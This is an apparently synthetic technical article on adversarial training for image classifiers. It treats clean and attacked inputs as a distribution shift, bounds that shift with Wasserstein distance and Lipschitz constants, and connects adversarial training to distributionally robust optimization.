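# Distribution shift between clean and adversarial data in adversarial training

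## Adversarial training and the two distributions it works with

Adversarial training makes a machine learning model, usually an image classifier, harder to fool. An attack algorithm changes each training input slightly to raise the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is), and the model then trains on the changed input with the original label. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes adversarial training as the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defenses against such attacks. The attacks are still a concern. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists "evasion", the security term for altering an input to get a wrong answer, among its keywords.

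In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked inputs, but most of the inputs it later receives are clean. Each kind of input has a distribution, which gives the joint probabilities of inputs and labels. P denotes the clean distribution and P_adv the adversarial one. Researchers have traced several of the method's difficulties, including some of its loss of accuracy on clean images, to the difference between the two.

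### Adversarial examples and how to find them

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an adversarial example as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The formal definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) does not require high confidence. When a classifier puts a clean image x in its correct class, another image z is an adversarial example at x if the classifier puts z in a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation radius.

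Measuring distance here requires a norm, which is a rule for calculating the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an attacker may alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual setting is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Each colour value in a digital image has 256 levels, so the attacker can move each value up or down by up to eight levels.

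The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the model's weights and the label fixed.
3. Move each pixel a small fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the loss goes up.
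4. If a pixel has strayed more than ε from its clean value, or outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

PGD is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. It is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the radius, because the loss has many separate local maxima there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

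That was nearly right for their own model but badly wrong for some later defenses. Croce and Hein point to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a model is very confident. The attack then stalls and the model looks robust. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that changes the model's answer; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Their results show that a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues to 44.04%, from a reported 47.04%. It lowered another defense from a reported 31.4%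 to zero, although the cross-entropy version of PGD alone had left that model at 89.48%.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when inputs are attacked within radius ε. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to measure every entry's robust accuracy. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 had a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust of them reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best conventionally trained model scores 99.5% on clean images, though part of that lead comes from better architectures. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of conventional models with the same or a closely related architecture.

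### Two training objectives

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over P small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each input with the worst loss within the radius:

minimize over θ: E_P [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its label, δ the change to the input, L the loss, and E_P the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from P. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, PGD computes an attack against the current weights, and then one ordinary gradient step on the attacked images updates the weights. That step treats the attacked images as fixed, even though changing the weights would change them. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks satisfy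 neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily.

This is adversarial-only training, since no clean images enter the loss. On CIFAR-10, training with seven PGD steps per image produced a network with 87.3% accuracy on clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture trained on clean images reached 95.2% clean accuracy.

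Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a weighted sum, which gives hybrid training:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x_adv, y)

where x_adv is the attacked version of x, in their case from the one-step method. They set α to 0.5 as a first guess, and it worked well enough that they never tuned it. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial-only training, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary training. Putting clean images back looks like the natural way to recover clean accuracy, but Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that it could weaken robustness considerably, and suggested that clean and attacked images belong to two different domains.

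### The adversarial distribution

The min-max formula contains only P, but writing the attack as a function gives a second distribution. Let f_θ(x, y) be the attacked version of x, the point within ε of x where the loss under weights θ is highest. *DSRM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a point exists because the loss is continuous in the input. P_adv is the distribution of the pairs (f_θ(x, y), y) when (x, y) is drawn from P. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the push-forward of P under the attack, meaning the distribution obtained by applying the attack to every draw from P. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) calls it the induced distribution and defines it with PGD in place of the exact maximum.

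The robust risk, which is the quantity inside Mądry and colleagues' minimization, then takes a familiar form:

robust risk = E_P [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

= E_P [ L(θ, f_θ(x, y), y) ]

= E_P_adv [ L(θ, x′, y) ]

The second line holds because f_θ picks out the maximum. The third holds because attacking a clean pair drawn from P gives a pair (x′, y) drawn from P_adv. So robust risk under P is ordinary risk under P_adv. Similarly, the hybrid loss is the ordinary risk under a mixture with a share α of its examples from P and the rest from P_adv.

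A real attack such as PGD may miss the worst point, so the risk on its images is at most the true robust risk. Evaluating with AutoAttack narrows the gap between the two, but it can't guarantee that no worse point exists within the radius.

This makes adversarial training look like a case of distribution shift, the standard problem in which a model is used on data unlike its training data. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) describes the usual version, in which training data come from a density p(x, y), test data come from a different density q(x, y), and ordinary training wrongly assumes the two are equal. For example, a classifier might be trained on scans from one hospital and used at another. The second hospital's scans do not depend on the classifier's weights.

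P_adv, by contrast, depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues' transfer experiments give a sense of how much. They tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on images attacked with seven-step PGD, keeping the radius fixed but computing the gradients on different networks. Its accuracy was 50.0% when the gradients were its own, 64.2% when they came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on clean images, compared with 87.3% on clean images. The clean test images were the same each time, so these are three adversarial distributions built from one P, and only the first is the network's own P_adv. P_adv also moves during training, because every update changes the weights.

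The other peculiarity is that each attacked image has a known clean original, at most ε away and with the same label, whereas a scan at the second hospital has no known counterpart at the first. This pairing bounds the Wasserstein distance between P and P_adv, which is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. It also supplies labels for the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the process to active learning, in which a person labels new points chosen by the model, except that here a simple rule copies the label from the nearby clean point.

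Copying a clean image's label to its adversarial version is safe only while ε is small. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform gray square, which the copied label no longer describes.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier one can write P_adv down without running an attack. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the classifier compute the score w·x + b and answer with its sign. The margin of an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is correct. Adding δ to the input changes the margin by y times the sum of the products w_i δ_i. Under an ℓ∞ limit each δ_i lies between −ε and ε, so no pixel can lower the margin by more than ε|w_i|. The attacker achieves that on all pixels at once by choosing δ_i = −ε · y · sign(w_i). If we ignore the limits on valid pixel values,

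margin after the attack = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

The strongest attack on a linear classifier reduces every example's margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The fast gradient sign method finds this attack in a single step.

The loss of margin grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. An image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If the weights have an average size of 0.05 (a figure chosen for illustration), an attack with ε = 0.25 reduces every margin by 9.8. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier of this kind, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits attacked at ε = 0.25.

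Adversarial training also simplifies here, because substituting the attacked margin into the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), removes the inner maximum. The result resembles L1 regularization, which adds a penalty on the sum of absolute weights to the loss. But here the penalty is inside the loss, and it fades once an example's margin is large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that it may never fade if the model is too weak to fit the clean data well, and that adversarial training then just makes the fit worse.

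To produce P_adv, the attack shifts the whole positive class by −ε·sign(w) and the whole negative class by +ε·sign(w), without changing the shape of either. The shift depends only on the signs of the weights, so most small updates leave P_adv unchanged. But when a weight crosses zero, the attack on that pixel reverses, and both classes jump by 2ε along that pixel's axis. A tiny change in the model can therefore abruptly change the data it trains on.

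The formula also shows how the best weights can differ between the two distributions. Suppose a feature with positive weight w_i averages μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class. It adds w_i·μ to the average clean margin and w_i·(μ − ε) to the average attacked margin. If μ is smaller than ε, the feature helps on P and hurts on P_adv. Zhang and colleagues analyze a model with strong features, whose average is above ε, and weak features, whose average is below it. They prove that adversarial training with radius ε never lowers the weights on the strong features and never raises those on the weak ones. This improves robustness, but the classifier loses some of the information that the weak features carry about clean inputs.

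### What the two distributions leave open

Each clean example and its adversarial version differ by at most ε in pixel space, but a model's accuracy on P and P_adv can differ greatly, as in the example of the 3s and 7s. A useful measure of the shift has to connect the pixel distance to the difference in accuracy.

It is less clear whether one set of weights can fit both distributions. A linear model faces a direct conflict over its weak features. Deep networks are more flexible because they can hold their output nearly constant around each training point and still give different answers at different points. Size evidently matters, since Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting one class for every image, even though they could learn an accurate classifier from clean images. But large networks also lose clean accuracy, and limited capacity is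 only one possible reason for the loss.

The trainer chooses the attack radius ε. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, so training doesn't have to balance them. As ε grows, the classes in the linear example shift further, more features change from helpful to harmful, and each reversal of the attack moves the training data further. How much clean accuracy a deep network loses at a given radius, and whether training still converges there, are questions for experiment as much as theory.

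## Bounding the shift with Wasserstein distance

Every attacked input lies within ε of its clean original, so the Wasserstein distance between P and P_adv is at most ε. The loss can rise under attack by at most this distance times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss can change. For most networks, this limit is so high that accuracy could still fall to zero.

### Couplings and Wasserstein distances

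Picture each distribution as a pile of sand with a total mass of 1. A plan for turning pile Q₁ into pile Q₂ lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The formal name for such a plan is a coupling. It is a joint distribution over pairs (u, v) in which u, taken alone, has distribution Q₁ and v, taken alone, has distribution Q₂. The p-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

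W_p(Q₁, Q₂) = min over couplings of ( E[ d(u, v)^p ] )^(1/p)

Here d(u, v) is the distance from u to v, and p is at least 1. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since a plan that attains it may not exist.) W_1 is the smallest possible average distance moved. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) defines W_∞ as the limit of W_p as p grows. It equals the smallest possible maximum distance moved, ignoring moves that have probability zero.

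For example, let Q₁ have half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let Q₂ have half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves all the mass by 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 2. The average move is 1 in both plans, so they tie under W_1. Under W_2, the first plan gives 1 and the second gives about 1.41, because squaring gives long moves more weight. Under W_∞, they give 1 and 2. Pydi and Jog note that W_p ≤ W_q ≤ W_∞ whenever p ≤ q, so an upper bound on W_∞ is also an upper bound on all the others.

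### The proof that the shift is at most ε

Gao and colleagues prove the bound as a lemma, on which they then build a training method for language models. In the notation used here, where f_θ(x, y) is the attacked version of x, the proof runs:

W_p(P, P_adv) = min over couplings of ( E[ ‖u − v‖^p ] )^(1/p)

≤ ( E_P[ ‖x − f_θ(x, y)‖^p ] )^(1/p)

≤ ( E_P[ ε^p ] )^(1/p) = ε

The first line defines the Wasserstein distance. The second uses a particular coupling, which draws (x, y) from P and pairs x with its attacked version. This coupling is valid because x has the clean distribution and f_θ(x, y) has the adversarial one. The inequality follows because the distance is the minimum over all couplings, so it can't exceed the value for this one. The last line holds because the attack moves no input by more than ε, which also gives W_∞(P, P_adv) ≤ ε. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine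 Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) had earlier noted briefly that an attack induces a coupling, so the clean and attacked distributions are close in any Wasserstein distance.

Gao and colleagues state the lemma for the ℓp norm with the same p as in W_p, but the argument works for any norm, as long as the same norm limits the attack and measures how far points move. The attack doesn't have to be strong either. PGD, a single gradient step and random noise within the radius all satisfy the bound.

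The last line does not depend on the weights θ, so the bound is the same for an untrained network, a conventionally trained one and a robust one, even though their accuracies under attack may differ greatly.

The bound can be exact. The worst attack on a linear classifier shifts every point in a class by the same vector, whose ℓ∞ norm is ε, so the class mean also moves by ε. The average distance moved under any transport plan is at least the distance between the two means, so W_1 is exactly ε for each class.

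### Counting the labels

For other data, the bound can be very loose, at least if one looks only at the inputs. For instance, a negative example might lie at 0 and a positive one at ε, each with half the mass. A classifier that labels inputs above ε/2 as positive, with a score that increases steadily with the input, is right on both. Within a radius of ε, the worst position is ε for the negative example and 0 for the positive one. The attack therefore swaps the two examples, which leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

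Both before and after the attack, half of the inputs are at 0 and half are at ε. The input distribution is unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance between the clean and adversarial inputs is 0, even though accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%. The pairing used in the proof moves every input by ε, although the optimal transport plan for the inputs alone leaves them all in place.

What changed was the match between inputs and labels, so the distance has to include the labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, treat each example as a pair and add a charge for changing its label:

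d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + c·|y − y′|

With labels of +1 and −1, changing a label counts as a distance of 2c, so the Wasserstein distance in the swap example is the smaller of ε and 2c. Setting c to 0 leaves only the distance between inputs, which is zero. Once 2c is at least ε, the distance is ε. Pydi and Jog rule out relabeling by computing a separate distance for each class. In the example, the negative class has moved from 0 to ε and the positive class from ε to 0, so each distance is ε. The proof above holds under all of these conventions because the attack keeps every label, so the pairing never involves relabeling.

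A swap like this requires examples of different classes within ε of each other, and standard image datasets have almost none. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes was 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031 (8/255). The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220.

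If all the images in a finite set are at least 2ε apart, including those within a class, the proof's pairing of each clean image with its own attacked version is an optimal transport plan. Each image moves at most ε under this pairing, whereas moving it to the attacked version of another image would cover a distance of at least ε. W_1 therefore equals the average perturbation size. In the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation has size ε if even one pixel reaches the limit, so on such data W_1 is close to ε for nearly any network under nearly any attack that uses the full radius. Since W_1 here measures the attack radius, measuring the attack's effect on the model requires a quantity that depends on the model.

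### From distance to loss

That something is the Lipschitz constant. A function g is L-Lipschitz if

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L · d(u, v) for all u and v

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. For a differentiable function it equals the largest size that the gradient reaches anywhere, as Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, explain. Here g is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights and the label fixed.

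W_1 has a second formula, its dual form, which involves functions in place of transport plans. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it to bound the generalization error of adversarial training, the gap between performance on a finite sample and on the full distribution:

W_1(Q₁, Q₂) = max over 1-Lipschitz functions g of ( E_Q₁[g] − E_Q₂[g] )

So the cost of the cheapest plan equals the largest difference in averages that any function with slope at most 1 can have between the two distributions. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, then the loss divided by L is 1-Lipschitz and is one of the functions in the maximum. Multiplying back by L gives

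| risk on P_adv − risk on P | ≤ L · W_1(P, P_adv) ≤ L · ε

One can also prove the bound without the dual form. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes an arbitrary coupling, writes the difference between the two averages as the average of g(u) − g(v), bounds each term by L times the distance between u and v, and then chooses the coupling that minimizes the average distance.

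The bound also depends on how W_1 treats labels. If W_1 is computed within each class, the bound holds when the loss is L-Lipschitz in the input. If W_1 allows labels to change and assigns a distance to each change, the loss must also change by at most L times that distance when the label changes. If W_1 ignores labels, the bound is false. In the swap example, the right-hand side of the bound is zero, but the loss still rises.

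In adversarial training, we hardly need W_1 to get the bound L·ε, because the loss on each attacked image exceeds the loss on its clean original by at most L·ε, and so the same bound holds on average. The Wasserstein version is more useful when the examples in the two distributions aren't paired. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) uses an L·W_1 term to bound the extra error on real data of a classifier trained on synthetic data, and notes that similar bounds are common in domain adaptation, the study of models that move from one data source to another. It also notes that a model with a smaller L can't fit the data as closely, so the bound may fall at first and then rise again as L decreases. Wang and colleagues apply the inequality to the distributions from successive rounds of training.

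A bound of the form L·ε is tight for the margin of a linear classifier. The margin's Lipschitz constant L with respect to the ℓ∞ norm is ‖w‖₁, so the bound equals ε‖w‖₁, which is exactly how much the strongest attack reduces every margin.

### How a small radius permits a large drop

A change of eight levels out of 256 looks negligible, but the attacker can make it everywhere at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. If each moves by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is

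√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

In the ℓ2 norm, the bound on the shift is 1.74 rather than 0.031. Attacks constrained directly in ℓ2 commonly use a radius of 127/255, or about 0.5. The choice of norm changes how the product L·ε splits between L and ε, but not the attack itself. A Lipschitz constant defined with respect to ℓ2 distance must be multiplied by 1.74, and one defined with respect to ℓ∞ distance by 0.031. Multiplying an ℓ2 constant by 0.031 would understate the limit by a factor of 55.

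The other factor, L, can be much larger. The simplest estimate of a network's L is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists such products for several small CIFAR-10 networks. They are about 325, 446 and 632 for three networks trained without controlling L, and between 0.99 and 1.53 for four trained to keep L small. With an ℓ2 move of 1.74, a constant of 325 allows the vector of class scores to shift by as much as 566, and the corresponding limit on the cross-entropy loss is in the hundreds. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so this limit rules out no outcome of practical interest.

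These products are upper estimates, and the true constants may be far smaller. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Khromov and Singh therefore compare the product of spectral norms with a lower estimate, the largest gradient at any training point. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the large photograph dataset ImageNet, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower estimate. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training began, because it grows exponentially with depth.

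The lower estimate is probably nearer the truth. Khromov and Singh trained a small network on a two-dimensional problem with three classes, where they could measure the slope densely, at a million points. This gave a value of 144, against a lower estimate of 136 and an upper estimate of 389. The slope was greatest near the boundaries between classes, where an attack depends on it. Training also makes networks steeper. In one fully connected network, the lower estimate grew 63-fold during training.

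*TRACE* (2026), which bounds changes in risk under distribution shift, replaces the global constant with a high quantile of the gradient sizes measured on held-out examples. This gives a usable number, but the bound is no longer guaranteed, because an attacker can search for the steep places that the quantile leaves out.

Yang and colleagues measured steepness within the allowed attack radius of each test image. For each image, they searched for the point that maximized the change in the network's outputs (summed over classes) divided by the ℓ∞ distance from the image, then averaged the maximum ratios over images. Two of the training methods they compared are gradient regularization, which penalizes large input gradients on clean images, and TRADES, a method related to adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Some of their CIFAR-10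 results at a radius of 0.031 are given below.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| TRADES (strong penalty) | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

Multiplying by the radius gives an estimate of how far the outputs can move under attack, about 13.2 for the conventional network and 0.8 for the adversarially trained one. The attacker has the same budget against both networks, and their adversarial distributions are about equally far from P in pixel space. The difference in robust accuracy comes from how steeply each network's outputs change with its input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports a similar pattern using certified upper bounds instead of a search. A network trained with a penalty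 on its input gradients had smaller local Lipschitz bounds than a conventional one, and PGD fooled it less often at all eight ℓ2 radii tested, from 1/256 to 1/2.

However, robust accuracy depends on steepness relative to each image's margin, not on steepness alone. Gradient regularization brought the estimate almost as low as adversarial training did, yet accuracy under attack was less than half as high. One reason is that L·ε limits the loss, while accuracy is not a Lipschitz function of the input, because predictions change abruptly from right to wrong at the decision boundary. Consider a two-class model that gives the correct class a probability of 51% on every clean image and 49% on every attacked one. Its cross-entropy loss rises by only 0.04, but its accuracy falls from 100% to zero. If a model's confidence in the correct class instead drops from 99.9% to 60%, its loss rises by 0.51,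 but it makes no errors.

A network doesn't have to be steep to fit the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier whose scores have a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r and which is correct everywhere within r of the data. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r could be 0.106, which gives a constant of about 9.4. The construction uses the distance from an input to each class, so it requires knowing where every class lies. The proof shows that such a classifier exists for these images, but not that training would find one that also works on new images.

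### Other measures of distance between distributions

Two of the most common alternatives to Wasserstein distance, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation distance, are poorly suited to adversarial examples. The KL divergence from Q₁ to Q₂ is the average, over draws from Q₁, of the logarithm of Q₁'s density divided by Q₂'s. It is infinite if Q₁ puts mass where Q₂ has none. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the distributions don't overlap.

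Neither depends on how far apart the mass is. If all of the mass sits at one point and an attack moves it by ε, total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, however small ε may be. Arjovsky makes this point about adversarial examples specifically: the attacked inputs may have no overlap with the clean ones even though they are geometrically close, and the KL divergence and its relatives can then be arbitrarily large. (Total variation belongs to the same family but can't exceed 1.)

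In high dimensions, two distributions can overlap everywhere and still have a total variation distance close to 1. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one class of images follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each of 3,072 independent pixel values, and that an attack shifts every value by 8/255. The clean and adversarial distributions overlap, but their total variation distance is 0.999 because one can tell them apart almost perfectly by combining the small shifts in all the pixels.

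| Change to the data | W_1 (ℓ∞) | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves by ε | ε | 1 | infinite |
| Two examples swap, inputs only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two examples swap, labels kept | ε | 1 | infinite |
| Gaussian class shifts by 8/255 in every value | 0.031 | 0.999 | 24.2 |

Total variation has the advantage of needing no Lipschitz constant: for every classifier, accuracy on P and on P_adv can differ by at most the total variation distance between them, with labels included. But when that distance is 1, the bound allows accuracy to fall from 100% to zero, whether the attack can change each pixel by one level or a hundred. Wasserstein distance shrinks smoothly to zero as the attack radius does, which is why theorists who train against a ball of distributions around P often use it to define the ball.

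### How robustness carries over between distributions

Wasserstein distance can also bound robustness itself. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, wanted to know when a classifier trained on synthetic images would stay robust on real ones. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an input to the nearest point that h gets wrong. An input that h already misclassifies counts as zero. They then define the conditional Wasserstein distance, which computes W_1 between the two distributions separately for each class and averages the results over the class frequencies. Their theorem covers any classifier and any two distributions D and D̃ with the same class frequencies:

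| average robustness on D − average robustness on D̃ | ≤ conditional Wasserstein distance between D and D̃

The proof uses the optimal transport plan within each class, which pairs every input x from D with an input x″ from D̃ that has the same label. Let x′ be the nearest point to x″ that h misclassifies. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x″ plus the distance from x″ to x′. The nearest error to x can't be farther away than x′. Averaging over all pairs shows that robustness on D is at most robustness on D̃ plus the transport cost. Swapping D and D̃ gives the other direction.

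The bound does not include the network's Lipschitz constant, however steep the network is. Moving an input changes its distance to the nearest error by at most the distance moved, so that distance, as a function of the input, always has a slope of at most 1.

P and P_adv have the same class frequencies, and pairing each clean input with its attacked version bounds the conditional distance between the two distributions by ε. The theorem therefore applies, and an attack can lower average robustness by at most ε. A network can still fail completely within this bound. If a conventional network's clean images lie on average 0.01 from the nearest error, an attack with a radius of 0.031 can reduce that average to zero.

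The theorem also covers the mixtures that hybrid training uses. Sehwag and colleagues show that replacing a share p of the proxy data with real data multiplies the bound by 1 − p, so a mixture with a share α of clean examples is at most (1 − α)ε from P.

In general the bound can't be improved. For any classifier, Sehwag and colleagues build a second distribution by moving each input the same fraction of the way towards its nearest error, and the loss of average robustness equals the conditional Wasserstein distance. This construction is a kind of attack on one fixed classifier, and they leave open whether some learning algorithm could do much better on average.

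They also checked the theorem numerically on synthetic data with ten classes, each a Gaussian in 128 dimensions. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to be robust on this data, changed the mean and covariance of every class to create proxy distributions, and compared the change in the network's average robustness with the distance. W_1 has no closed formula for Gaussians, so they used W_2, which has one and is never smaller than W_1. The change in robustness always stayed below the bound. Since the theorem is proved and W_2 makes the bound even looser, the experiment mainly checks the calculation and gives little information about how closely the distance would predict robustness on real images.

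Sehwag and colleagues compared seven image generators. Because the conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples, they trained a discriminator, a network that tells real images from synthetic ones, while an attacker perturbed both kinds. They recorded how far the discriminator's accuracy exceeded 50% at each attack radius and took the area under that curve. Four times this area is a lower bound on the conditional distance.

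Without perturbations, a standard discriminator separated real CIFAR-10 images from synthetic ones with 98.3% to 99.9% accuracy for all seven generators. Every generator's total variation distance from the real data is therefore at least about 0.97, which leaves little difference between them. The area under the robust curve ranged from 0.06 to 1.55. When Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers on a million images from each generator and tested them on real images, each increase in area came with a drop in robust accuracy, from 53.1% at the smallest area to 32.4% at the largest. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard score for the quality of synthetic images, ranked the generator StyleGAN ahead of the diffusion model DDPM, although training on StyleGAN's images gave a lower robust accuracy (45.0%) than training on DDPM's (53.1%).

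## Training against every distribution within a Wasserstein radius

Besides measuring the shift between P and P_adv, the Wasserstein distance can define what a model trains against. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst expected loss over all distributions Q within a set distance of the data distribution:

minimize over θ: max over Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

The allowed distributions Q form a ball of radius ε around P. Work on adversarial attacks usually makes the cost of changing a label infinite, so the attacker can move inputs but can't change their labels. For p = ∞, the problem is the same as adversarial training. For finite p, the attacker has more freedom, and networks trained in the ordinary way lose far more accuracy than they do for p = ∞.

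### Why adversarial training is the p = ∞ case

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, credit this observation to Staib and Jegelka (2017). For any weights θ, the two worst-case losses are equal:

max over Q with W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ] = E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

To prove it, one shows that neither side can be smaller than the other.

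The left side is at least as large as the right. The strongest attack moves no input by more than ε, so P_adv lies in the ball, and the expected loss under P_adv equals the right side.

The right side is at least as large as the left. For any Q in the ball, W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε, so some coupling pairs each clean input x with an input x′ that has the same label and lies within ε of x. The loss at x′ can't exceed the highest loss within ε of x. Averaging over all pairs shows that the expected loss under Q is at most the right side. This holds for every Q in the ball, including the worst one.

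(The argument assumes that each input has a worst point within the radius, which is true when the loss is continuous.)

The two sides are equal for every θ, so the same weights minimize both. To the extent that PGD finds the worst points, adversarial-only training therefore protects against every distribution made by moving each input by at most ε, not just P_adv. This includes shifts caused by random noise and by attacks computed on other networks.

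The limit applies to each input separately, which is why PGD can attack images one at a time. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, state this for a finite dataset, where the attacker's best plan moves all of an image's probability mass to the worst point within ε. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* describes another route to the same equivalence, which replaces the limit with a penalty for moving inputs. If the penalty is zero up to a distance of ε and infinite beyond it, the attacker does exactly what a fixed-radius attacker does.

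### Spending the budget unevenly

For finite p, the constraint applies only to an average. The attacker needs a coupling in which

E[ ‖x − x′‖^p ] ≤ ε^p

Since W_p never exceeds W_∞, the W_p ball of radius ε contains the W_∞ ball of the same radius, as well as distributions in which a few inputs move much farther than ε. With p = 1 and mean movement limited to 8/255, an attacker can leave nine-tenths of the images unchanged and move the other tenth by 80/255. In general, the attacker can move a share q of the images by ε/q^(1/p). For a tenth of the images, this distance is about 25/255 at p = 2 and 10/255 at p = 10, and it approaches 8/255 as p grows.

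An attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible needs to know only how far each image lies from its nearest misclassified point. Moving an image that distance, r, uses r^p of the attacker's budget, which averages ε^p per image. The best plan starts with the images that have the smallest r and continues until the budget runs out. Le and colleagues credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2023) with this reduction to a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited capacity with the items that have the most value per unit of weight and may take part of the last one. Taking part of an image means moving only some of its probability mass.

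Suppose a classifier is right on every clean image and its nearest error is always 10/255 away. An attack that can move each image by at most 8/255 never succeeds, so robust accuracy is 100%. With a Wasserstein radius of 8/255 and p = 2, the attacker can move (8/10)² = 64% of the images across the decision boundary, which reduces accuracy to 36%. At p = 1, the attacker can move 80% of them, and accuracy falls to 20%. To limit the drop in accuracy at p = 1 to ten percentage points, the classifier's nearest errors would need to be 80/255 away.

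A model that performs well on every distribution in a W_p ball of radius ε also resists ordinary attacks at ε, because the ball contains every distribution those attacks can produce. The converse is false, as this classifier shows.

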